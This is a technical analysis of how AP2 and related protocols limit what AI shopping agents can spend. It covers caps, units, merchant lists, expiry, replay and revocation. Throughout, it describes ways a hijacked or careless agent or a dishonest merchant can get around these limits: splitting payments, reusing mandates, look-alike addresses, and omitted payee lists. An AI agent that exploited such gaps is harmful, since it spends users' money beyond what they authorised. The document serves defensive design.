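A daily allowance of $20 permits $140 of spending over seven calendar days. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total for stablecoin permissions by multiplying the allowance by the number of periods that overlap with the permission's lifetime. A permission that lasts seven days from noon on Monday overlaps with eight calendar days, so the same allowance permits $160 if it resets at midnight. A permission with no end date has no total limit.

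The researchers tested 30 periodic allowances whose totals exceeded what the user had approved. A simulation of the intended payment accepted all 30 because one day's payment was within the limit. When they withdrew the allowance in every available period, the payments outside the approved limits came to $25,501 in test money.

If a $20 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $20 at 23:59 and another $20 two minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, would block the second payment. Kova Wallet uses rolling limits.

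An agent with permission to pay repeatedly can get around a per-payment cap by splitting a payment. Under a $100 cap, for example, it can pay a $180 bill as two payments of $90. A budget or a limit on the number of payments can prevent this.

A split payment can stay within both the cap and the total and still not be what the user approved. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a mandate for one payment of ten tokens with an allowance of ten, a standing permission that lets another account withdraw tokens. The mandate permits only a single payment of ten, while the allowance also permits two withdrawals of five. Neither withdrawal is too large and the total is correct, but a shop that receives half the price may not send the goods. The researchers therefore treat the two withdrawals as part of the authority gap, the difference between what a mandate allows and what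 the signed payment lets its holder do.

In AP2, an open mandate with a $10 budget and on-demand use works like the allowance and is designed to permit two $5 payments. On the checkout side, AP2 doesn't yet let an agent split one open mandate across several orders, so an agent with permission to buy shoes and socks has to buy both in one order. AP2's documentation warns that any future support for splitting would have to prevent duplicate orders.

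An agent can also make a duplicate payment by retrying in good faith. Suppose it sends a $50 payment, receives no answer and signs another. Each payment is within a $50 limit, but if both go through, the user pays $100. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* includes 30 such pairs. A check of the displayed payee, amount and expiry accepted all of them, because it looked at each authorisation separately. The researchers' own checker added the two amounts and rejected every pair.

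A longer list of payees can also raise the total. In Dakota's system, each payee has a separate budget unless the mandate sets an overall ceiling. With two payees at $500 each, the agent can spend $1,000, and adding a third raises this to $1,500 without changing any amount the user approved. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the mandate has a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments.

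### Cents read as dollars

All these checks work only if everyone reads the amounts in the same unit. AP2 defines the limits in `payment.amount_range` as whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, such as cents for US dollars. The complete sneaker sample follows this rule, with 20000 for $200. But AP2's short example of the same constraint has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which are clearly dollar amounts. Google had not corrected the example by 25 August 2026, four months after it released version 0.2, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

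The budget's maximum is more ambiguous because AP2 describes it as a "number" and gives no unit. The example value, 1000.00, looks like dollars, but the payment amounts that a verifier has to add up are in cents.

| Number in the mandate | Intended limit | Misreading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20000 | $200 | $20,000 | Permits a payment 100 times too large |
| Cap of 100.50 | $100.50 | About $1 | Refuses almost every purchase |
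| Budget of 1000.00 | $1,000 | $10 | Refuses almost every purchase |
| Budget of 100000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | Permits total spending 100 times too large |

Users soon notice a limit that is too small because payments are refused, but they may not notice one that is too large until an agent makes an expensive mistake. Suppose a user sets a limit of $200, stored as 20000 cents, and the provider's software converts each payment to dollars but not the cap. It would compare 15000 with 20000 and approve a $15,000 payment. The errors that You and colleagues tested on stablecoin payments include reading cents as dollars.

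The approval screen may not reveal a mismatch in units. The trusted surface could correctly read 20000 as cents and display $200, and the user could sign it, while the credential provider's software reads the same number as $20,000. The signature would still be valid because the signed text hasn't changed.

The units in AP2's sample cart are easy to mix up. The readable copy in the documentation lists the price as 199.0, but the encoded copy that the merchant signed lists it as 19900. A developer who built a cart from the readable copy would use the wrong unit.

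Multiplying every amount by 100 isn't a reliable fix, because not every currency divides into 100 parts. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit in the standard that AP2 uses, so a limit of ¥20,000 is written as 20000. Software that multiplied it by 100 would permit ¥2,000,000. The Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 parts, so the same software would set a limit ten times too low.

Decimal amounts can also cause rounding errors. In many programming languages, 0.1 plus 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a verifier with a budget of 0.30 could refuse a payment of 0.20 after one of 0.10. Using whole numbers of cents avoids this. A verifier should therefore reject a cap of 100.50 instead of rounding it or guessing the unit, and AP2 could remove most of the remaining doubt by using the same whole-number format for budgets.

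## Limits on merchants, products and categories

Merchant limits are harder to check than amount caps. Any two verifiers that read amounts in the same unit will agree that $199 is less than $200, but they may disagree on whether a shop is on an allowlist, because one business can have several names, websites and bank accounts, and other businesses can imitate some of them. Product limits are similarly difficult, because somebody has to turn a request for running shoes into a list of product codes before ordinary code can check it.

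### Two lists of permitted merchants

AP2 has separate merchant lists for checkout and payment. The open checkout mandate can contain `checkout.allowed_merchants`, which the merchant checks, and the open payment mandate can contain `payment.allowed_payees`, which the credential provider checks. Each entry is a merchant record with an identifier, a name and an optional website. A payment passes the check if its payee is on the list.

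The payee list protects the user better than the checkout list against a dishonest shop, which could skip the checkout list check instead of refusing its own sale. The credential provider can enforce the payee list by withholding the means of payment. However, the agent writes the payee's name in the closed payment mandate, so it could name a permitted shop and give the payment token to a different one. AP2 therefore requires the merchant's payment processor to confirm that the token belongs to this checkout.

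The agent reveals only the list entry for the shop it is paying, and under AP2's checkout rule a list with no readable entries fails. A merchant could still count the hidden entries and learn how many other shops the user had approved. To prevent this, AP2 lets the trusted surface add decoys, which are extra hashes that don't correspond to any shop.

A missing payee list has the opposite effect from an unreadable one, because it lets the agent pay anyone. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a request for one camera. A dishonest merchant's pricing tool returned an amount range but no payee, so the software that drafted the mandate left out the payee list. The approval screen described the unrestricted payee as flexibility for checkout, and the user signed. The researchers recommend that the trusted surface show clearly when the list is missing and refuse to sign unless the user has explicitly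 agreed to leave the payee unrestricted.

### What makes two merchants the same

AP2 doesn't specify which fields of two merchant records have to match. The identifier is required, but the documentation's short examples of both lists give only names and websites. The complete sneaker sample includes an identifier, `merchant_1`. AP2 describes the identifier as unique but doesn't define who issues it, so two payment platforms could each use `merchant_1` for a different shop.

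| Field compared | Rejects the right shop if | Accepts the wrong shop if |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The shop moves to a platform that issues a new one | Two platforms issue the same one |
| Name | The shop changes its name or spells it differently | Another business uses the same name |
| Website | The shop sells through several web addresses | The address expires and somebody else buys it |
| Legal entity | The owner sells the shop to another company | One company owns several shops and the user approved only one |
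| Payout account | The shop changes banks | Several shops receive money through one account |

The merchant identifier is probably the best field for software to compare if the mandate also names the identifier's issuer, though users are more likely to recognise the website. Requiring every field to match exactly would be safer but would reject genuine shops over trivial differences, such as a "www" at the start of a web address.

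Somebody also has to confirm that the identifier, website and business belong together. AP2 requires a payment initiation service, which starts bank transfers on a customer's behalf, to use the web domain in its EU certificate. The certificate ties the website to an identified company. AP2 has no equivalent rule for merchants.

The merchant's signature on the cart partly fills this gap, but it shows only that the cart came from whoever controls the online profile with the merchant's public keys. An agent may also find merchants through AgentCards, online documents that list another agent's identity and web address. According to Aviv and colleagues, the specification for these cards doesn't require a signature, so an attacker could alter a card at its source, in transit or in a stored copy.

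Some card companies rely on a private register of merchants. Spade's *Merchant-locked cards* describes a service for cards, such as company expense cards, that work only at chosen merchants. The user selects the permitted merchants from Spade's database. When a payment request arrives, Spade identifies the merchant and recommends that the card company approve or block the payment. The merchant doesn't have to sign anything, but the limit depends on Spade identifying merchants correctly.

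### Look-alike shops

Suppose a user wants to buy from `merchant-choice.com`, and an attacker runs a copy of the shop at `merchant-cholce.com`, with an "l" in place of the "i". If the genuine address is already on the allowlist, a comparison of web addresses rejects the copy because one character differs.

The danger comes earlier, when the agent drafts the list. If the agent finds the attacker's site first and includes it in the draft, the user may approve it without noticing the misspelling. Every later check then passes, because the attacker signs the cart with its own valid key and the payee matches the list exactly.

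The trusted surface could reduce this risk by looking up the shop in its own register instead of displaying whatever the agent wrote. It could also warn users before they approve a shop they have never bought from.

### From a merchant's name to its account

AP2's merchant records don't contain a bank account or blockchain address, so somebody has to work out where the money should go.

For card payments, the merchant's processor checks the business when it signs up and keeps a record of the account that receives the money. The merchant can therefore change banks without invalidating any mandates. But a fraudster who tricks the processor into changing that record would receive the money from purchases made with valid mandates.

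A payer needs the recipient's account number before making a bank transfer. Banks in the UK and the EU check whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the account. A similar check could help with agent payments, although many shops trade under a different name from the company that owns their account.

Stablecoin payments go to a blockchain address, which on Ethereum and similar networks is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. You et al. point out that a wallet can't check such an address against a merchant identifier without a trusted register linking the two. They examined AP2's sample code for x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments over the web. The code takes the recipient's address from the payment request, which the merchant writes. A facilitator, the service that submits the payment to the blockchain for the merchant, then compares the signed payment with that same request.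 If the request contains an attacker's address, the signed payment contains it too and passes the check.

The researchers propose that the wallet look up the merchant's addresses in a register when the user approves the mandate, then check each payment against them. They tested the payment check with x402's standard software on a local blockchain. The buyer had approved up to 25 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, for one shop. A 25 USDC payment to that shop went through, and their checker refused to sign a request for the same amount to another payee. The checker already had the correct address, so the test didn't measure how reliable the register would be.

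Software is also better than people at spotting look-alike addresses. You et al. generated 180 payments to addresses that shared their first and last four digits with the approved one. Checks that used the buyer's approved address accepted none of them, and even a simple comparison of the displayed fields rejected them all. A person who looks only at the ends of an address would miss the difference, and a type of fraud called address poisoning relies on this habit. Comparing a payment with the merchant's request doesn't give this protection, because the request can contain the look-alike address too. When the researchers ran x402's check against requests written by the merchant, it accepted 690 of 780 unauthorised payments, which included wrong amounts, dates and addresses.

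A wallet can look up a shop's payment address at approval or just before paying. If it fixes the address at approval and the shop later changes it, the agent's payment will fail or go to the old address. Looking it up just before paying gets the current address but gives an attacker longer to tamper with the register. Even when the address is correct, some blockchain contracts let the spender choose another recipient.

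### Marketplaces and hidden sellers

On a marketplace, the business the user approves may not be the one that supplies the goods. Suppose a user lets an agent buy a $50 camera from a marketplace. The marketplace chooses one of its independent sellers, signs the cart in its own name and receives the payment. Both merchant lists contain the marketplace, so the purchase passes, even if the user has never heard of the seller.

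If the camera is counterfeit, the signed documents identify the marketplace but not necessarily the seller. Aviv and colleagues warn that the hidden seller may control the price, the delivery and the facts needed to settle a dispute. They list this among their 48 threats to AP2, but not among the eight they rate as high risk.

Approving the marketplace is often good enough. Many users think of it as the shop, and it may refund them no matter who supplied the goods. The seller matters more if the user wants to buy directly from the manufacturer or avoid a particular supplier. A marketplace could put the seller's name in the signed cart, since AP2 leaves the cart's format to other protocols. However, AP2 has no constraint that would check the name.

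A limit on products can sometimes restrict the agent to one seller instead. If the marketplace gives each seller's offer its own product code, the mandate can permit only the code for the preferred seller's offer. This won't work if all sellers of the same camera share one code.

Other platforms host independent shops that take payments in their own names, so the payee list has to name the individual shop. If the platform collects the shops' money in one account, a verifier that compares payout accounts could mistake one shop for another.

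### Limits on products

The `checkout.line_items` constraint contains one or more requirements, each with a quantity and a list of acceptable products. The example in AP2 requires one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of a particular sock. A cart with the red shoes and the socks passes, but a cart fails if it has both pairs of shoes or only one of the required items.

Matching is harder when the lists overlap. Suppose one requirement accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red shoes, and the cart contains one pair of each colour. A simple program might use the red pair for the first requirement, find nothing left for the second and wrongly reject the cart. It should use the blue pair for the first requirement and the red pair for the second.

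AP2 suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard way to find the largest number of items that can be matched at once. The cart passes if that number equals both the total quantity required and the total quantity in the cart. In this example all three numbers are two.

Because the totals have to be equal, the agent can't add an extra product. The same rule blocks some harmless carts, such as those where the shop lists a free sample or a paper bag as a separate item. The constraint also can't express "up to three pairs" or "add the socks if they are in stock".

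The rule is unclear when the quantity is more than one. If a requirement is for two pairs and lists red and blue as acceptable, the matching method permits one of each. But AP2's description of the product list requires "one and only one" of the acceptable products to be present, which could mean that both pairs must be the same colour.

### What "size 10 running shoes" can become

AP2 identifies a product by a code and a title, and only the code has to match. The code will often be an SKU, the number a shop uses to track its own stock. An agent buying shoes, for example, therefore has to find suitable pairs and list their codes before the user signs.

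| Part of the request | What code can check | What code cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | The quantity is 1 | Whether the shop sends one pair |
| Running shoes | The product code is on the approved list | Whether the product is a running shoe |
| Size 10 | The code is for a size 10 version | Whether the user meant a US or a UK size |
| Comfortable | Nothing | Whether the shoes suit the user |

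The sneaker sample includes the size in its product code, which ends in `womens_9_0`, so the code for another size wouldn't match. But the title in the open mandate is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the approval screen showed only the title, a user who wears a size 10 could sign without noticing that the agent had chosen a 9.

A list of codes also excludes any suitable shoe that the agent didn't find in time. If a shop adds a better and cheaper pair the next day, the agent needs a new mandate to buy it.

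Product codes from different shops can clash because AP2 lists the permitted merchants and the permitted products separately. Suppose code 1234 means running shoes at one approved shop and headphones at another. A mandate for the shoes that permits code 1234 and both shops would also permit the headphones, since the product title doesn't have to match. A separate mandate for each shop would avoid this, as would a code that means the same thing everywhere, such as the number under a product's barcode.

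Verifiable Intent has a similar limitation. Mastercard lists amounts, payees and merchants as limits that software can enforce, while a product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information.

The safest way to handle a word like "comfortable" is for the merchant to ask the user to confirm, as AP2 allows, but then the agent cannot complete the purchase on its own.

### Categories and the gift card problem

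Many people would find it easier to approve a category, such as groceries, than a list of shops or products. AP2 0.2 has eight types of payment constraint and two types of checkout constraint, none of which covers categories. Verifiable Intent's limits on purchases cover merchants, products, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments, but not categories. Borthwick and Msebenzi's IETF draft would add limits that depend on outside conditions rather than on category.

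A company could define its own category constraint for AP2. AP2 requires the definition to include a unique name, a list of fields and an exact method for checking them. A verifier that doesn't support the new type can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the final purchase directly.

A category limit could use the four-digit merchant category codes that card networks already have. Each merchant's bank or payment processor assigns it a code based on its main business, such as 5411 for supermarkets and grocery stores. Card issuers receive the code with the payment request and already use these codes to block certain types of spending, such as gambling.

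A merchant category code describes the business, not the items in the cart. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $150 on groceries, and the issuer permits payments only to merchants with code 5411. The agent goes to a supermarket's website and buys $30 of food and a $120 gift card for an electronics shop. The code is correct and the total is within the limit, so the issuer approves the payment. An ordinary card payment request doesn't include a list of items, so the issuer can't detect the gift card. Whoever has the gift card can spend $120 on electronics, and none of the mandate's limits apply to that purchase.

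The same rule would also block some grocery purchases, such as milk from a petrol station or pharmacy, because those businesses have a different code.

AP2's product limits would stop the gift card purchase, because the card's code wouldn't be on the approved list. But the user would have to approve every grocery item in advance, which removes most of the convenience of approving a category. A new checkout constraint based on each product's category might work better. Health spending accounts in the United States already use a version of this. The pharmacy's checkout system compares each item with a list of eligible medical products, and the account pays only for items on the list.

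For AP2, shops would need to agree on what counts as a grocery and label their products accordingly. Each shop would also have to check the limit itself, since the payment side doesn't normally receive the cart. A careless or dishonest shop could label a gift card as food and approve its own sale. If the signed cart included the label, the user could at least use it as evidence in a dispute.

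## Expiry, single use and revocation

Limits on amounts, merchants and products don't stop an agent from using a mandate twice, or from using it after the user has changed their mind. To prevent this, a verifier needs to know the time, which mandates it has already accepted and which ones the user has withdrawn. Only expiry is easy to check, because the mandate can contain an expiry time and the verifier has a clock.

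### Four times in one purchase

| Time | Where it appears | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | `iat` ("issued at") | How old the mandate is |
| Expiry | `exp` | How long verifiers should accept the mandate |
| Execution | `execution_date` in the closed payment mandate; `not_before` and `not_after` in the open one | When the payment may take place |
| End of the payment credential | No AP2 field; the credential provider or card network decides | How long the merchant can charge the card token |

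AP2 recommends setting an open mandate's `exp` to the smallest value that still lets the agent finish its task, but it doesn't require an expiry time. In the sneaker sample, only the open mandates have an `exp`, but it also limits the closed mandates because the verifier checks both. When the user is present, there is no open mandate, so a closed mandate without `exp` has no time limit.

Both `iat` and `exp` are measured in seconds since the start of 1970. Some programming languages give the time in milliseconds instead, and a developer who forgot to convert it would set an expiry more than 50,000 years away.

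If a closed payment mandate has no `execution_date`, the payment should happen immediately. If the open mandate has an execution constraint, the date must fall between `not_before` and `not_after`. AP2's example of this constraint ends at 23:59:59 UTC on 30 April 2026, which is just before 5 pm in California. An agent paying for a Californian user that evening would miss the deadline, even though it would still be 30 April there.

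An agent can also schedule a payment for after the open mandate expires. Suppose an open mandate expires at 6 pm today, and at 5 pm the agent presents a closed mandate for a payment next Friday. Both mandates are valid when the credential provider checks them, and AP2 doesn't specify whether the provider must check the expiry again on Friday. If it doesn't, `exp` limits when the agent can commit the user to a payment, but not when the money leaves the account. A user who approved a permission that "expires today" might not expect to be charged next Friday.

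The card token may outlast the mandate. If the provider releases a 24-hour token one minute before the mandate expires, the merchant can still charge it the next day. AP2 requires the provider to scope the token appropriately, but not to make it expire with the mandate. Some stablecoin permissions similarly allow spending after their deadline.

Expired mandates remain useful as evidence. AP2's dispute rules require repeating the merchant's original checks. Software should check expiry against the time of purchase, because using today's date would reject almost every disputed mandate. Aviv and colleagues warn that AP2 doesn't tie a receipt to the period in which its mandate was valid, so a stale receipt could settle a payment under an expired authorisation.

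### Why expiry doesn't prevent reuse

The open mandate stays valid for almost an hour after the sneaker purchase, long enough for the agent to buy many more pairs at $199. The mandate has no recurrence constraint, so the user presumably approved only one purchase, but AP2 doesn't require verifiers to refuse a second.

Reuse can take two forms. Somebody can send an exact copy of a closed mandate (a replay), or the agent can sign a new closed mandate under the same open one. Aviv and colleagues treat both as one threat. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single shopping agent and 6.7 for a team of agents, whose members could use the same permission at the same time. Both scores are below their high-risk threshold of 7.

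Each closed mandate contains a random value, called a nonce, that lets a verifier recognise and refuse exact copies. The `aud` field (short for "audience") names the intended recipient, but the sample's values are `merchant` and `credential-provider`, which would match any firm in that role. A unique identifier, such as the firm's web address, would be safer.

The nonce and audience fields don't stop the agent from signing a new closed mandate, because the new one has its own nonce and a correct audience. The verifier therefore needs a separate record of which open mandates the agent has used.

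| What the verifier stores | What it can refuse | How long it needs the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces of accepted closed mandates | An exact copy | Until the closed mandate can no longer pass |
| Open mandates and their number of uses | A second purchase under a single-use permission | Until the open mandate expires |
| Card tokens released for each purchase | A new token while an old one still works | Until the old token is used, cancelled or expired |
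| The result of each request | A second charge when an honest agent retries | Until the agent can no longer retry |

A verifier should identify an open mandate by the part the user signed, which doesn't change, rather than by the `sd_hash` field. The hash changes if the agent reveals a different shop from the allowlist, so a used mandate could look new and a second purchase could go through.

A verifier that pays before recording that a mandate has been used might crash between the two steps and later pay again. Recording the use first prevents this, but a crash could then block a purchase that was never paid for. The verifier can avoid both problems by marking the mandate as "in progress" and checking what happened to the payment before accepting another attempt. *SPEC Mandate v1*, a specification from a small open-source project, includes rules for replays, retries and crash recovery.

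Several credential providers can each accept the same single-use mandate once, for the same reason that they can jointly exceed a budget.

### What the receipt rule achieves

AP2's main rule against double spending is that a shopping agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Read literally, this rule would also prevent a subscription's second payment, because the first one produces a success receipt. This is presumably unintended, since AP2 has a constraint for repeated payments.

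The rule works well for an honest agent that gets no reply. The agent waits to learn what happened to the first $50 payment instead of signing a second. But AP2 sets no time limit, so if the reply is lost, the agent could wait until the mandate expires. A better rule would let the agent resend the same closed mandate and receive the original result.

The rule can still work if an attacker has hijacked only the language model. AP2 requires the agent's software to protect receipts from the model, and ordinary code can refuse to sign again without a valid rejection. The model can't forge a rejection because the verifier signs it, and it can't reuse an old one because each receipt contains the hash of a particular closed mandate. If the model hides a receipt, the code keeps waiting.

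An attacker who controls the signing code or has stolen the agent's key can ignore missing receipts and sign as many closed mandates as they like, so the rule gives no protection. Only the verifiers can then prevent a second purchase, but under AP2 credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates and are not required to.

A dishonest merchant could also abuse the rule. Suppose it receives a card token for $199, sends the agent a signed rejection and keeps the token. The agent can then buy the shoes elsewhere, and the merchant charges the first token anyway. The credential provider can prevent this by cancelling the first token before it releases another, or by refusing to release another if the merchant has already charged the first. AP2 allows providers to cancel earlier tokens but doesn't require it.

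### A runtime check for reused mandates

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay found in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) that AP2 version 0.1 required verifiers to check a mandate's signature and expiry, but not to reject a mandate that had already been accepted. The specification also left a gap in context binding, which means tying a mandate to the task and merchant it was meant for. Even without an attacker, automatic retries and parallel agents can submit the same mandate twice.

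The team proposed a checkpoint between the agent and the merchant or payment firm. It works as follows:

1. The checkpoint verifies the signature and rejects any mandate more than 60 seconds old.
2. It hashes the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, then compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the nonce and, if it is new, records it in the same uninterrupted step. Two simultaneous copies therefore can't both pass.
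4. It forwards the request only if every check succeeds.

The researchers tested the two new checks separately and together.

| Checks | Same mandate submitted again | Mandate moved to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With nonce check | Rejected | Accepted |
| With context check | Accepted | Rejected |
| With both | Rejected | Rejected |

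The full system took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests per second. In the breakdown, verifying the signature takes 2.5 milliseconds, a step any verifier would need. The nonce and context checks add only about 1.2 milliseconds.

The system blocked every attack in the tests, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used simulated agents and a mock merchant, and a correct program should reject any nonce already on its list. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) doesn't credit the system with an end-to-end demonstration against a running deployment. A large payment firm would also need to keep the list of used nonces synchronised across its data centres, because two centres whose lists differed for a moment could both accept the same mandate.

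The system would also reject some legitimate retries. It records the nonce before the merchant receives the request, so if the merchant's server then fails, a second attempt looks like a replay. The agent would need a new closed mandate, even though no payment had been made.

Clock errors can let a copied mandate pass. The checkpoint deletes each nonce 60 seconds after its first use. If a mandate's timestamp is five seconds ahead of the checkpoint's clock, the mandate stays acceptable for 65 seconds, and a copy could pass in the last five, after the nonce is deleted. The checkpoint should keep each nonce until its mandate can no longer pass, and reject timestamps too far in the future.

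Lan and colleagues report that the list of nonces needed about 12 megabytes of memory in tests that each lasted only 10 seconds, or about 120 bytes per request. At the same rate, a full 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes, and recording single-use open mandates that last 30 days would take about 3 terabytes. A payment firm could still manage this, but the record would have to survive restarts and be shared between servers.

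Version 0.2 of AP2 does more for context binding than for single use. The links between the signed documents now prevent anyone from moving a mandate to another order, provided verifiers check the links. For single use, it adds the receipt rule and optional checks by verifiers. Aviv and colleagues therefore still list replay as a threat to version 0.2, and their security requirements make the verifier responsible for enforcing single use.

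### How a user can withdraw a mandate

AP2 0.2 doesn't define a message for revoking a mandate. It recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but leaves management by a separate wallet out of scope. In *Standardize Mandate Verification Flow*, a feature request on the project's GitHub page, shivankgoel asks for a way to revoke mandates.

A "cancel" button in the agent's app may only delete the app's copy of the mandate. That is enough if the agent is honest and there are no other copies. A hijacked agent could keep using the mandate, since the signature is still valid and the merchant doesn't know that the user has cancelled it.

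| Method | What it stops | Does AP2 define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the mandate in the agent's app | Further use by an honest agent | Recommends a management tool, without details |
| Cancel the agent's key | Every mandate tied to that key | No |
| Revoke the user's credential | Every mandate signed under it, at all agents | No; the issuer's system handles it |
| Cancel the card token | Further charges to that token | Partly; providers may cancel tokens after overlapping mandates |
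| Add the mandate to a status list | One mandate | No |
| Wait for expiry | One mandate | Yes, through `exp` |

Cancelling a key or credential only works if verifiers find out about it, and credential systems often have a procedure for this. Italy's digital wallet documentation, for example, requires the wallet to send a notification when a user deletes a credential, according to *Digital Credential Revocation and Suspension*. But revoking a credential because of one unwanted shoe purchase would also stop the user's grocery agent. If the agent company signs mandates with its own key, cancelling that key would stop all its customers' agents.

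A status list is more precise. The publisher gives each mandate a position in a list of ones and zeros, and changes that position from zero to one when the user withdraws the mandate. A list for a million mandates takes only 125 kilobytes. Each mandate contains the list's address and its own position. Verifiers download the whole list, so the publisher doesn't learn which mandate they are checking.

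AP2 mandates can include a revocation field from the credential format they build on, but AP2 doesn't require the field or tell verifiers to check it. Somebody also has to publish a list showing which mandates have been revoked. If the agent company signs the mandates, it would probably publish the list too, and the user would rely on the same company to authorise its agent and to stop it.

Ardur's *revocation v0.1*, from a small open-source agent project, combines short lifetimes with a status list and messages that notify other systems of a change. Short lifetimes limit the damage if a message gets lost.

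### When revocation races with payment

Suppose a user cancels a mandate for a pair of shoes at 12:00, and the agent presents it at 12:01. The credential provider downloaded the status list at 11:55 and will use that copy until 12:10. The copy doesn't include the cancellation, so the provider releases a card token. The user pays for the shoes even though the provider followed its rules.

Sending the cancellation directly to the provider shortens this delay, but the provider could still check the mandate, receive the cancellation and then release the token. To avoid this, it needs to check for cancellation and mark the mandate as used in one uninterrupted step, as Lan and colleagues do for nonces.

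The effect of a late cancellation depends on how far the payment has gone. If the provider has released a token but the merchant hasn't charged it, the provider can still cancel the token. Once the issuer has approved the charge, the user usually needs the merchant to cancel the order or give a refund. The app should tell the user which of these has happened, because the user could otherwise take "mandate cancelled" to mean that no money will move.

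The credential provider is probably the simplest place to cancel a mandate that permits one card. The provider already needs a record of used mandates, so it could treat a cancelled mandate as one with no uses left. The cancellation would take effect at once, without a public list of cancelled mandates. The merchant wouldn't know about the cancellation, but it wouldn't receive a token.

### Three purchases that take time

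A user pre-orders a $70 game in March, and the shop plans to charge for it when it ships on 15 May. The agent could sign the closed mandate in March with that execution date, but if the release slips to 3 June, the date is wrong and nobody can change it without a new signature. A card hold doesn't solve this, since holds usually last days or weeks.

The agent could instead wait until the game is ready to ship, then ask the shop for a new signed cart and sign the closed mandate. The open mandate would have to last into June, with some allowance for delays. The user could still cancel before shipping, and the closed mandate would be new enough to pass a 60-second check. However, the shop would have no payment commitment in March, so it might not reserve a copy.

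Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100 within 30 days. The authorisation has to last the full 30 days, so AP2's advice to use the shortest workable life doesn't reduce the risk much. Mastercard's overview of Verifiable Intent lists price watching as a use for its permissions of up to 30 days.

If the user finds the shoes in a local shop on day 9, the agent can still buy a second pair for the next 21 days. The user therefore needs a reliable way to cancel, and the provider has to keep a record for the whole month of whether the agent has used the mandate. Weekly mandates would shorten that period to a few days, but the user would have to approve four renewals, and the agent could miss a sale while waiting for one.

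Recurring payments were on the roadmap in AP2 version 0.1, and version 0.2 supports them with the recurrence constraint. Suppose a user authorises 12 monthly payments of $15 to a streaming service and cancels the service after the fourth. The mandate would still permit the other eight payments, or $120, because cancelling the service doesn't change the signed document. Verifiable Intent's 30-day limit reduces this risk, but the user would have to sign again about once a month.

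Withdrawing the mandate doesn't necessarily end a subscription. The user may still owe money under the contract, and the service may have stored the card details during the first purchase. The mandate's recurrence constraint covers payments the agent makes, so it wouldn't stop the service from charging a stored card without presenting a mandate. To stop both kinds of payment, the user would need to cancel the subscription with the service, withdraw the mandate and, if charges continued, ask the card issuer to block them.

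## How merchants and payment firms verify an authorisation

A spending limit protects the user only if somebody checks the document that contains it. If a credential provider compared the price with the cap but didn't check the signature, it would accept a cap the agent had written itself. A merchant that checked the signature but not the hash of the cart could accept a genuine approval for a different order.

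### The checks in order

AP2 gives its rules for verifiers on several pages and leaves the details of the signature chain to Oliver's draft. For an unattended purchase, they add up to roughly this procedure:

1. Check the type and version. The `vct` field must match exactly, for example `mandate.payment.open.1` for an open payment mandate and `mandate.payment.1` for a closed one.
2. Check the signature on the open mandate and who made it. The key must belong to an agent company on the verifier's trusted list, or to a user whose credential comes from a trusted issuer.
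3. Check the agent's key. The key in the open mandate must verify the signature on the closed mandate.
4. Check the hashes. Each readable field must match its hash in the signed text, the closed mandate must contain the hash of this open mandate, and the cart must match the hash in the closed mandate.
5. Check the time and any earlier use. Neither mandate may have expired, the nonce must be new, and the open mandate must have a use left.
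6. Check the fixed values. If the open mandate already specifies one card, the closed mandate must specify the same card.
7. Check each constraint. A constraint that the software doesn't recognise counts as failed.
8. Record the use and return a signed receipt.

Software should finish steps 2 to 4 before it relies on any limit, because until then the limits are unverified text from the agent. AP2 requires most of this procedure, but the check for earlier use is optional unless the mandate has a budget or recurrence constraint.

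The version check stops old software from misreading a new format, such as one that measures budgets in cents instead of dollars. AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the version number. The rules and samples include it, but the tables of fields give the required values as `mandate.payment` and `mandate.checkout`, without a number. Software that followed the tables would reject AP2's samples.

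When the user is present, the verifier directly checks the user's or the agent company's signature on the closed mandate, and steps 3, 6 and 7 don't apply.

### Who performs each check

Each verifier runs the procedure on the mandates it receives.

| Verifier | What it receives | What it checks | What it doesn't need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Open and closed checkout mandates | The cart, the products and the list of permitted merchants | The spending cap |
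| Credential provider, and the network if there is one | Open and closed payment mandates | The amount, the payee and the card or account | The contents of the cart |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token and the hash of the cart | Whether the token belongs to this cart | The contents of the cart |

Hiding the cap from the merchant helps the user, because a shop that knew its customer would pay up to $200 could raise a $180 price. But AP2's design may reveal the cap. In its example of an unattended purchase, the payment token contains the payment mandates, and the agent sends the token to the merchant, who passes it to the processor. Signing a mandate doesn't encrypt it, so the merchant can read the cap unless the provider encrypts the token or replaces the mandates with a reference number.

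AP2 requires the credential provider to evaluate every constraint in the open payment mandate, including the one that links the mandate to an open checkout mandate. The provider doesn't receive the checkout mandate, so it can't check that link. A provider that followed the rule literally would refuse AP2's own $200 sample. The processor can check the link because the merchant sends it the hash of the open checkout mandate, so in practice the provider probably has to leave this check to the processor.

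AP2 lets firms delegate their checks, so a small shop might ask its payment processor to verify checkout mandates. Aviv and colleagues want each verifier to perform the checks for its own role instead of relying only on another firm's checks. If a processor performs both the shop's checks and its own, a single bug can affect both. The researchers built a scanner for AP2 systems that looks for inconsistencies between the roles, among other tests, but they evaluated it only on their own testbed.

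### The $200 sample

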